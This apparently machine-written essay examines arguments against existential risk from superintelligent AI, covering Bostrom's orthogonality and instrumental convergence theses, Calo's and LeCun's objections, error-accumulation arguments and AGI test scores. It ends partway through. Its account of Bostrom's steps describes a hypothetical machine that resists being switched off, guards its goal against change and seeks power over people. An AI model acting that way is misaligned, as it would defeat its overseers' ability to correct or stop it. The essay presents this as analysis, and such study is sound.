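# Arguments against existential risk from superintelligent AI: that no machine rivals human intelligence, and that none would want to dominate

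## Bostrom's argument and the two claims against it

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that machines far more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, made the best-known case for taking that possibility seriously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar public warnings, and several prominent AI researchers replied that the fear was misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo condensed their reply into two claims. The no-rival claim is that there is no path to a machine that rivals human intelligence across all domains. The no-motive claim is that a superintelligence would not seek world domination unless someone programmed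 it to.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom's argument runs as follows:

1. People can build a superintelligence, or can build a machine that goes on to produce one.
2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal.
3. Most final goals would give it a reason to gain power and to stop people from interfering.
4. A machine far ahead of all its rivals could succeed.

Bostrom called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", not an inevitable one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, takes "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction. In wider use, the term also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

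Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A superintelligence therefore has far more general intelligence than any person, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across the whole range of tasks that people can do. A chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays, because its ability is limited to chess.

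Bostrom expects an intelligence explosion, an idea that I. J. Good put forward in 1965, so nobody would have to design a superintelligence directly. A machine that is good at AI research improves itself, the improved version is better at making improvements, and after a short time the machine far exceeds human ability. The first machine can be "perhaps sub-human in most respects", as Bostrom puts it in a passage that Agar quotes, so long as it has a talent for coding and AI research.

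The step about goals concerns agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions to bring about some result. Writers in this field say that an agent wants something when its choices tend towards that thing, whether or not it has any feelings about it. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. According to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom's book doesn't define final goals. The commentary describes them as an agent's reason for being, to which everything else it does is tailored.

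Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already named the two middle steps. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns what is possible and assigns no probability to any particular goal, so a superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as consistent with it as one devoted to paperclips. The worry is that good goals are hard to choose. In an example from Bostrom's book, a machine given the goal "make us smile" achieves it by paralysing human faces into permanent grins.

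Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few things are useful for nearly every purpose. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay on, because it cannot make any more once it is switched off. It also has a reason to protect that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if someone gave it a different one. Metal, energy, money and greater skill at planning would all help it make more. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose final goal is to cure cancer. Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources," because they might interfere with the machine and because they occupy and are made of material it could use.

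Swoboda and colleagues list the advantages that, according to the argument, would help the machine succeed, including strategic planning, speed, memory and persuasion, and note that it could foresee attempts to shut it down. Agar grants that if a superintelligence formed the goal of wiping out humanity, people could probably do little to stop it. But he denies that Bostrom has shown such a goal to be likely, and accuses him of conflating the two claims. Bostrom's many stories of machines that outwit their keepers support only the claim that a machine with this goal would succeed. Support for the claim that a machine is likely to form the goal has to come from the earlier steps of the argument, which Calo's critics dispute.

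### Calo's essay and its sources

Calo wrote for policymakers and students who were new to AI, and said at the start that he had no formal training in the subject. Most of the essay concerns justice, the use of force, safety, privacy and jobs. Part III, about four pages long, discusses what he calls the AI apocalypse. He thinks AI poses no existential threat, or at least "not in anything like the foreseeable future". He then attributes the two claims to leading figures in AI who, in his judgement, have "convincingly challenged" Bostrom.

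Calo's no-rival claim is that there is "simply no path toward machine intelligence that rivals our own", which he qualifies with "across all contexts or domains". He grants that a purpose-built machine can beat anyone at chess, but he finds nothing in the research literature on machine learning, search or reinforcement learning (training in which a reward signal makes successful behaviour more likely) that points towards a full model of even a lower mammal's intelligence. His fallback is the no-motive claim that, even if people did one day create a superintelligence, they would have no grounds for expecting it to seek "world domination" unless someone had "programmed" that aim into it.

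Calo cites journalism as support. For the no-rival claim, he refers to Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, from March 2015. The magazine reported the view of Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, that human-level AI was a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal, which made superintelligence moot for the foreseeable future. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI firm Vicarious, told the magazine that the field was "a long way away" from anything that should concern the public. Both statements are mostly estimates of how far off such AI is, and "no path" is a much stronger claim than either. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, worried about fear-mongering instead of AI. By 2023, Bengio was himself publishing on catastrophic risk from AI, in work that Swoboda and colleagues cite.

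Calo's essay cites a July 2017 TechCrunch interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but only for his remark that the alarmists do not work in AI. An earlier draft, quoted in The Irish Times (2017), had made a similar point about their lack of formal training. Brooks had given a more substantial argument a year before the interview to WBUR (2016), a public radio station in Boston. He said that people misjudge machines because they generalise from performance as they would with a person. A chess grandmaster can usually teach and coach, but the programs that now outplay every grandmaster can only sort moves into best and not best. A striking result in one domain is therefore weak evidence of ability in the next, and even a long list of such results need not amount to general intelligence.

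For the no-motive claim, Calo relies on LeCun, whom he paraphrases as saying that computers do not have testosterone, citing a report by the US broadcaster NPR. Another NPR item from the same month gives a fuller version of the remark. LeCun told the reporter Aarti Shahani that the desire to dominate socially goes with testosterone and not with intelligence, and that AI systems will have no testosterone. Musk had just told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential threat to civilisation, and journalists were collecting responses. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that Brooks responded by proposing to regulate the self-driving system in Musk's cars. LeCun's remark was a retort in the same quarrel, which explains its tone. It suggests an argument, but LeCun did not develop it there.

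### Three threats and an opportunity cost

Calo separates three ways in which AI might end humanity. In the first, a machine "wakes up" and kills everyone on purpose, out of hatred or to make room for itself. Calo considers this a Hollywood scenario with almost no support in computer science. In the second, a machine kills everyone by accident while blindly pursuing an arbitrary goal. He illustrates this with the paperclip machine and King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He grants that the scenario has some appeal, since computers do what people tell them to do and not what people want, but he thinks it unlikely because the machine would have to be too primitive to question its goal yet clever enough to defeat humanity. In the third, a malicious person or group uses AI to compromise nuclear security, destabilise markets or incite violence. Calo finds this perhaps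 more worrying, though he sees few ways for such an attack to end humanity.

The division between malicious and blindly obedient machines does not fit Bostrom's argument neatly. Calo groups killing "to make more room for itself" with killing from hatred, but a machine that clears people out of the way to make paperclips would be making room for itself without hating anyone. LeCun's remark about testosterone is a reply to the fear of a malicious machine, not to the fear of the blindly obedient one that Bostrom mainly has in mind.

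Calo says the strongest argument against dwelling on these scenarios is their opportunity cost. Policymakers and research funders have limited attention, and a remote catastrophe can divert it from the harms that AI already does. He fears that too much focus on such a catastrophe could discourage investment in research on AI's present effects on society. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says the real trouble is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world. Swoboda and colleagues later set out a similar complaint, the Distraction Argument, as a series of premises. They found it largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not declined, and in some cases had grown, while talk of existential risk increased.

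The argument from opportunity cost also cannot show how large the risk is. Calo concedes that the threat, if real, "would seem to dwarf all other policy concerns", and that even a remote chance of it deserves some attention. How much attention is too much depends on how likely the threat is, which his two claims address.

### What each claim would block

Bostrom's argument fails if any one of its steps is false. The no-rival claim is that superintelligence is unattainable. If no machine can ever match people in every area, none can far exceed them, and it doesn't matter what such a machine would want. The no-motive claim is that even if a superintelligence were built, its goals would not lead it to seek power. If that is right, people need not fear a takeover even by a machine as capable as Bostrom imagines. Either claim would be enough by itself if it were true without exception. Bostrom's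 defenders must therefore answer both, because if they refute only the no-rival claim, critics can still fall back on the no-motive claim.

Each claim must be broad enough to block Bostrom's argument. "All contexts or domains" is a demanding standard, which a machine could fail just by being very bad at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. But Bostrom's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is below human level in most respects and excellent at AI research. Proof that no machine built by people will equal them at everything would leave that route open. To block the argument, the no-rival claim must also rule out either such a machine or the possibility that it could improve itself into something general.

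Similarly, the no-motive claim blocks Bostrom's argument only if it rules out instrumental motives for domination as well as final ones. On his account, a machine would seek control over people as a means to whatever final goal it has. He does not assume that anyone will make domination its final goal, or that a desire for power comes with intelligence, so showing only that machines will lack the human urge to dominate does not refute him. For the claim to cover instrumental motives, the instrumental convergence thesis must be false, or true only of agents unlike the ones that people will build.

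### How strong a version

People who deny that machines will rival human intelligence may mean one of three things. The mildest is that it will not happen soon. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, from July 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh cited his survey of 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom thought that machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away. Calo refers to a mainstream view that machines capable of forming an intent to harm are hundreds of years off. A stronger version, which Calo's remark about the research literature amounts to, is that present methods will not get there. General intelligence would then require some new idea, which could take any amount of time to find. The strongest version is that it will never happen by any method, which is the literal meaning of "simply no path".

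Evidence that would establish the mild version is far from enough to establish the strong one. A survey can support "not soon", and the failures of current systems can support "not by present methods", at least until better systems appear. Supporting "never" requires a reason why no arrangement of hardware and software could do what brains do, and Calo offers none. His conclusion about the foreseeable future depends only on the mild version.

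The no-motive claim has two readings that are easily confused. The first is that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to seek domination. This puts the burden of proof on those who are worried, and the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to meet it by supplying a reason. The second is a prediction that a superintelligence would probably not seek domination, which needs grounds of its own.

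Calo's wording fits the first reading, while LeCun's remark suggests the second by tracing domination to a hormone that machines lack. The psychologist Steven Pinker shifts between the two. Michael Shermer, writing in Scientific American, quotes him as complaining that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and as suggesting that it is "equally possible" for AI to be able to solve problems but have no interest in dominating anyone. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks domination is certain, but it would be an alarming forecast if "equally possible" meant even odds. Shermer goes further and says that traits such as acquisitiveness and vengeance are not "features any programmer would bother including". This gives a reason for the prediction, although a critic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that a machine can be a threat without emotions.

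### The claims as probabilities

Most people on either side would give each claim some probability between zero and one, and a small calculation shows how the two combine. The figures here are illustrations and not estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that general AI exists by some date, and a 10% chance that, if it exists, it then seeks control. The chance of both is the product:

0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%.

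Other values give other results:

| Chance of general AI by the date | 1% chance that it seeks control | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |

Halving either probability halves the product, which is zero only if one of them is zero. This is why, as noted earlier, either claim would suffice if it were true without exception. Moderate confidence in a claim does much less. Someone who is 90% sure that general AI will not arrive by the date, and 90% sure that it would not seek control if it did, is still left with a 1% chance of a machine that seeks control. In the 5% case, new evidence that shifts the probability of seeking control by one percentage point changes the result by half a point, five times the tenth of a point that results from an equal shift in the probability of arrival.

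The 10% has to cover every general AI in operation by the date, not only the first. If there were ten such systems, each with an independent 10% chance of seeking control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real systems would share designs and training methods, so their chances would not be independent, but the number of systems still matters. The 5% is the chance of an attempt, so the chance of a catastrophe is 5% multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success, the result is 2.5%.

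Slower progress towards general AI delays the risk, whereas a lower chance that machines would seek control reduces it. Suppose the chance of general AI is 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, and the risk of a control-seeking machine is 5% and 9% by those dates. If the sceptics are right about the pace and everything happens fifty years later, the risk by 2100 drops from 9% to 5%, which makes people alive in 2050 safer, but it reaches 9% by 2150, so people alive then face the same risk.

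A delay lowers the total only if something happens in the meantime to reduce the risk. Walsh told Discover that researchers were already working on safeguards and would probably have them ready in time. Agar likewise counts controlling a superintelligence among the problems that people can reasonably expect to solve, along with making longer-lasting batteries for electric cars. If fifty years of such work cut the chance of control-seeking from 10% to 2%, the total would fall from 9% to 1.8%. That improvement would come from the safeguards, so the argument from timing would depend on people having considered the problem worth working on before the machines arrived.

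## Do present methods lead to general intelligence?

In 2017, Calo had in mind specialized machines, such as chess programs whose skill did not carry over even to other games. In a footnote, Calo recalls the Australian computer scientist Mary Anne Williams remarking that people had been working on AI since the 1950s and robots were still about as smart as insects. Such evidence is a good reason to think that present methods will not produce general intelligence if they lack something essential, but a much weaker reason if they only needed more data, computing power and time.

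### Performance and competence

*Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes a machine's performance on a task from the broader competence that a person who did the task equally well would have. Rodney Brooks's warning against judging chess programs as if they were grandmasters rests on this distinction, which he also applied to the image-labelling networks of the time. A network could correctly label a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it lacked the broader competence. It could give the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it could not help a robot work out where to hold the baby's bottle.

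Two years later, Brooks gave a simpler example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review. If a stranger tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you can assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. The software that labelled photographs at the time could not answer any questions. Brooks added that people can cope with a small change in the rules of a game, but the programs that beat the world's best players at chess and Go could not have.

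The Frisbee example is now out of date. Language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and use tools, can answer such questions about a photograph. Brooks's general point still matters, but it has less force against a system that can do many related tasks. We can't observe competence directly, even in people, so we infer it from performance on related tasks. A machine that also answers the follow-up questions has provided more evidence of competence than one that only labels the picture. But a language model can still fail at something that no person with its other skills would get wrong, so a tester can't try a few tasks and assume it can do the rest.

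### Mitchell's fallacies and Marcus on reliability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asks why AI researchers keep expecting too much too soon. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Funding instead collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when rule-based "expert systems" turned out to lack the common sense that their human experts had never thought to write down. Mitchell attributes the repeated overconfidence to four fallacies:

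- **Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** People describe each success as a first step towards general AI. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
- **Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.** The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to give a computer an adult's skill at checkers than a one-year-old's perception and mobility.
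- **Wishful mnemonics.** Researchers name programs and tests after the abilities they hope for. When a machine outscored people on a test of "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers read better than humans, although the test covered only a small part of what reading involves.
- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, in which case a computer with the processing power of a brain might still lack something.

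These fallacies undermine arguments that general AI is near, but they do not show that it is far away, because bad reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. Mitchell calls it a matter of debate whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or whether "something more fundamental is missing". Progress since 2021 has been mixed. She lists conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, and language models now converse fluently. Movement through cluttered spaces has improved much more slowly. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote in a blog post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home. He knows the problem well, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But Bostrom's intelligence explosion requires a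 machine that can do AI research, and a machine could do that without being able to move around a home.

Mitchell's technical evidence is brittleness, meaning that AI systems make unpredictable errors in situations that differ from their training data. She attributes it to shortcut learning, in which a network learns statistical associations that give correct answers in training for the wrong reasons. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that brittleness makes deep learning unreliable, and that extra data makes the failures rarer without removing their cause. He thinks reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules alongside learned patterns. DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging of domains, and Mitchell borrows Marcus's reply that charades, which is easy for people, was in 2018 far harder for a machine than Go.

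Unreliability matters less when the work can be checked. If a machine finds a valid proof in one attempt out of twenty, a proof checker can discard the other nineteen and the machine is still useful. A self-driving car would be useless even if it drove safely on nineteen trips out of twenty. Marcus's argument is therefore most persuasive for tasks in which mistakes are harmful and hard to detect in time, and these include much ordinary work.

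### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun has the most detailed account of what present methods lack. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue a different approach. In July 2026, he told the RAISE Summit why he thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In September, he told students at Sciences Po in Paris that these models are very limited and offer no viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

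LeCun's main complaint is that language models learn from text and not from the world. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so it can assign a probability to every possible next word. This works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but he says that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He made this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026, in remarks that the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Writers also leave out most of what readers already know from experience, such as how a full cup behaves when tilted. A model that has only read about cups may repeat the usual statements about them but be unable to predict what a particular cup will do.

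The same gap makes planning difficult. To plan, an agent has to predict the result of each available action, compare the results and choose. A language model can write out a plan, but it does so by repeatedly choosing the next word, which does not require it to simulate the plan's consequences. LeCun also objects that these models have no lasting memory. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* summarises his argument that a model works within a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and does not learn from new experience.

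LeCun also complains that current methods need too much data. By common rough estimates, a child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, whereas large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. His favourite example is driving. In Seoul he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere without human help.

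The comparison with the teenager leaves out a lot of learning. A new driver has already spent about sixteen years watching objects move, and has a brain that evolution shaped for perception and movement. Moravec, whom Mitchell quotes, described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as encoding "a billion years of experience". Driverless taxis are also now a real, though limited, service. Brooks reports that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and that its remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. LeCun is correct that this falls short of level 5.

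Inefficient learning also does not by itself limit what a system can learn. A method that needs ten thousand times as much data as a child can still reach a child's level wherever that much data exists. It struggles where data is scarce, as it is for physical skills and for situations that nobody has met before. LeCun describes current systems in roughly this way. As 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), he said in Seoul that AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is important for anyone worried about Bostrom's route to superintelligence, since a machine that improves AI would rely heavily on both fields.

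### Predicting representations instead of words

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Given a video of a car passing a row of trees, a system that had to predict every pixel of the next few seconds would waste most of its computation on the leaves, whose movements are unpredictable and hardly matter. JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains.

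In outline, training works as follows. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part of the video, x, into a list of numbers, E(x), called a representation. It does the same for the missing part, y. A second network, the predictor P, tries to work out the representation of the missing part from that of the visible part. Engineers adjust the networks to reduce the error

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²,

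which is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. Because the error concerns representations and not pixels, the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the position and speed of the car. It could also cheat by giving every scene the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect and useless, so the training method has to prevent this.

To use such a system for planning, engineers also give the predictor a proposed action, such as braking or turning left. The predictor can then estimate the state that would follow, and use that state to predict the result of the next action. The system compares many sequences of actions this way and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun calls this kind of predictor a world model.

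AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International, and its first phase is research. The evidence for its approach is still thin. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's target but also "show current models stay brittle". Other researchers have made similar moves. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models. The funding and career changes show that informed people take the criticism seriously, but the technical question will remain open until a world model does something general that language models cannot.

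### The error argument

In May 2023 LeCun also published a mathematical argument, in a LinkedIn post that called language models of the usual kind "exponentially diverging and doomed". These models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, set out the argument in order to dispute it. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that the errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. The probability that an answer of n steps is correct is then

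(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps the probability is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. The table shows how these probabilities change with the error rate.

| Steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0% | 0.005% | 37% |

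If the error rate per step, e, stays fixed above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail. But the length a system can manage grows in inverse proportion to the error rate. The chance of success falls to one half after roughly 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether the limit is a paragraph or a year's work.

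Something like the problem LeCun describes does occur. During training, a model usually predicts the next word of text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured how errors built up as a result in the language models of the time, and found more errors than the average error per step would suggest. The standard measure of a model's quality reflects only that average, so it did not capture this effect.

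The formula's assumptions are much less secure. Many errors do no harm, since a model that picks a slightly odd synonym can still reach the right answer. Errors are not independent either, because each step depends on the text before it. This can help, as when earlier text makes the next word obvious, or it can hurt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model of the harmful case, in which earlier errors raise the chance of later ones. If the error rate at the first step is q and the strength of the effect is c, the rate at step t is approximately

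q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q and c both at 0.01, an error rate of 1% at the first step rises to about 2.7% by the hundredth, which is worse than under LeCun's assumption. These values are only illustrative, and the paper did not fit the formula to data. LeCun's critics therefore cannot answer him just by showing that errors are not independent. They also have to show that the dependence is mostly helpful, or that systems can repair the damage.

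Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it is mostly helpful. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large majority that grammar and context almost determine. In research they cite, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If the non-key tokens are nearly always right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ, where k is the number of key tokens and e_key is their error rate.

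But a small share of key tokens is not enough to remove the exponential decline. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly for a given error rate on key tokens. To avoid exponential decline, k must grow more slowly than n or stop growing. If a long argument depended on only 20 decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, it would succeed about 82% of the time however many words it took. Arbuzov and colleagues offer slow growth as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They have therefore shown that LeCun's formula need not apply, but have not established what should replace it.

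A stronger answer to LeCun's worry is that models can correct their mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the worry as a model's inability to roll back an early mistake, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning as a remedy. A standard model cannot delete a token it has already produced, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Arbuzov and colleagues describe such corrections as routine. If a model errs on 1% of steps, and checking fixes nine errors out of ten without introducing new ones, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. If checking fixes 99 errors out of 100, the chance is 90%.

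A system can also make several attempts and compare them. Arbuzov and colleagues report that taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, with no further training. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, a method that explored several lines of reasoning raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 74%. These methods work when separate attempts contain different mistakes. They help little when a model lacks a relevant fact, since it may give the same wrong answer every time.

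LeCun's formula describes any process that runs forward without correction, whether or not it involves neural networks or text. It would also apply to people if they never reread their work. A mathematician who made a mistake in one line out of a hundred would almost never produce a correct thousand-line proof without checking it. The formula is a good reason to ask how well a system detects its own mistakes, which only tests can establish.

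### Scale, reasoning, tools and memory

When critics say that present methods lack something essential, defenders' simplest reply is to point to the gains from scale. As networks have grown and trained on more data, they have predicted text better and gained abilities that earlier models lacked. A model can better predict the next line of a detective story or a physics solution if it tracks who was where or how the forces balance, so learning to predict text may also give it some knowledge of the world. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that the trend will continue. Brooks gives the example of the iPod, whose storage at a price of $400 rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes between 2002 and 2007. At that pace it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the top iPhone had 256. The trend stopped because buyers had enough room for their music.

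Reinforcement learning on reasoning changes what the model learns to do. Engineers give a model many problems with answers that a program can check, let it write out long attempts, and strengthen the patterns that lead to correct answers. Breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and abandoning a bad approach all help, so they become more common. A model trained this way is no longer trained only to predict the most likely next word, which was the starting point of LeCun's complaint. However, the method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, the two fields that LeCun exempts from his criticism. Tests are needed to show whether these habits carry over to law, management or plumbing.

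Tools compensate for some of a model's weaknesses without fixing them in the network. A model that makes arithmetical slips can write and run a short program, which will add a thousand numbers as reliably as ten. It can also run software tests to find out whether its code is broken. Outside memory helps too, since a system can save notes to a file and read them back when its context window has filled up. But saving notes is not the same as acquiring a skill. If a model's network stays fixed between training runs, it can carry forward only its notes, and a written list of tips would not capture everything an apprentice learns by fitting a hundred pipes.

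Critics may object that a language model with a checker, a search procedure and a filing system is no longer just a language model. This does not affect Bostrom's argument, because the danger comes from what the whole system can do. But it means that LeCun's claim that text prediction alone will not reach general intelligence could be true even if systems built around a text predictor do reach it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur notes that AMI Labs itself now presents world models as a complementary route to harder tasks, which suggests that future systems could combine world models with text predictors.

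### From "not these methods" to "not soon"

Even if LeCun is right that language models will never lead to general intelligence, whatever engineers add to them, general AI could still arrive soon by another method. To conclude that it is far off, a sceptic must also argue that other methods will take a long time to develop.

In another blog post, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that a new research idea usually needs ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to lead to solid laboratory demonstrations. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943, deep learning took over image labelling in 2012, and today's language models followed about a decade later. If general AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, this history suggests a long wait.

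But the missing idea may already exist. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, so ten to twenty years from then would be 2032 to 2042. It is hard to tell in advance which ideas will matter. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a few months before Calo's essay appeared. The literature in which he found no path therefore already contained the basis for systems far broader than any he described. Brooks writes in his 2015 essay that many researchers were sure that backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, had no future, and that "they were wrong", although he adds that it would have been no surprise if they had been right.

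Made-up figures can show how much the chance of general AI by 2045 depends on other methods. Someone might give systems built around language models only a 20% chance of leading to it by then, and some other method a 30% chance if those systems fail. The total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, or 44%, more than twice the figure for language models alone.

LeCun does not regard language models as the only route to general intelligence. Alliancy reports that he expects an intelligence superior to ours to emerge eventually, though not within three years. He told an audience in Seoul that progress would come gradually in many fields, with no sudden appearance of an all-powerful machine. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), but his technical case against language models can support that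 confidence only while the alternatives also fall short. In Paris he said that only an AI superior to humans could bring about the dangers described by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Alliancy's reporter concluded that the world models LeCun wants to build seem to be the ones to worry about. If they work, they will predict the results of possible actions and choose the actions that best serve a goal, which is what Bostrom's argument assumes a superintelligence would do.

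## What tests show about AI across domains

Calo denied that any path leads to machines that rival people "across all contexts or domains". Testing that claim requires deciding which people and which domains count. A machine that equalled the leading expert in every field would be far beyond any human being, so one capable adult is a fairer comparison. It also matters whether the domains include physical skills such as carpentry, because a machine with no body would fail at those.

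### Testing a model as psychologists test people

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition excludes physical skills such as carpentry. The paper's co-authors include Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marcus, one of deep learning's main critics.

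The definition relies on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for groups of tasks on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and assembled tasks like the ones psychologists use. A task might be to put nonsense words in alphabetical order, identify which flat shape folds into a cube, or name a person introduced the day before.

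| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (maximum 100)** | **27** | **57** |

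GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. In some other areas, it earned points overall but none for avoiding invented facts, visual reasoning, or adaptation. Testers measure adaptation with a card game in which the player has to infer the sorting rule from feedback.

Critics object to adding the scores up. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent, yet equal weighting lets such a system make up for its missing memory with speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero, and GPT-5 would score no higher than GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a model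 with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

The choice of abilities is just as open to dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that taking them from existing psychology stops anyone from passing a system by picking the subjects it is good at. But *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten leave out six physical or sensory abilities from the same theory, including touch and smell. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor skill half the weight in its measure of generality, so a system with perfect results on every mental task and no physical ability would score 50%. The gap between machines and people therefore depends partly on the choice of weights, which no experiment can settle.

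### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

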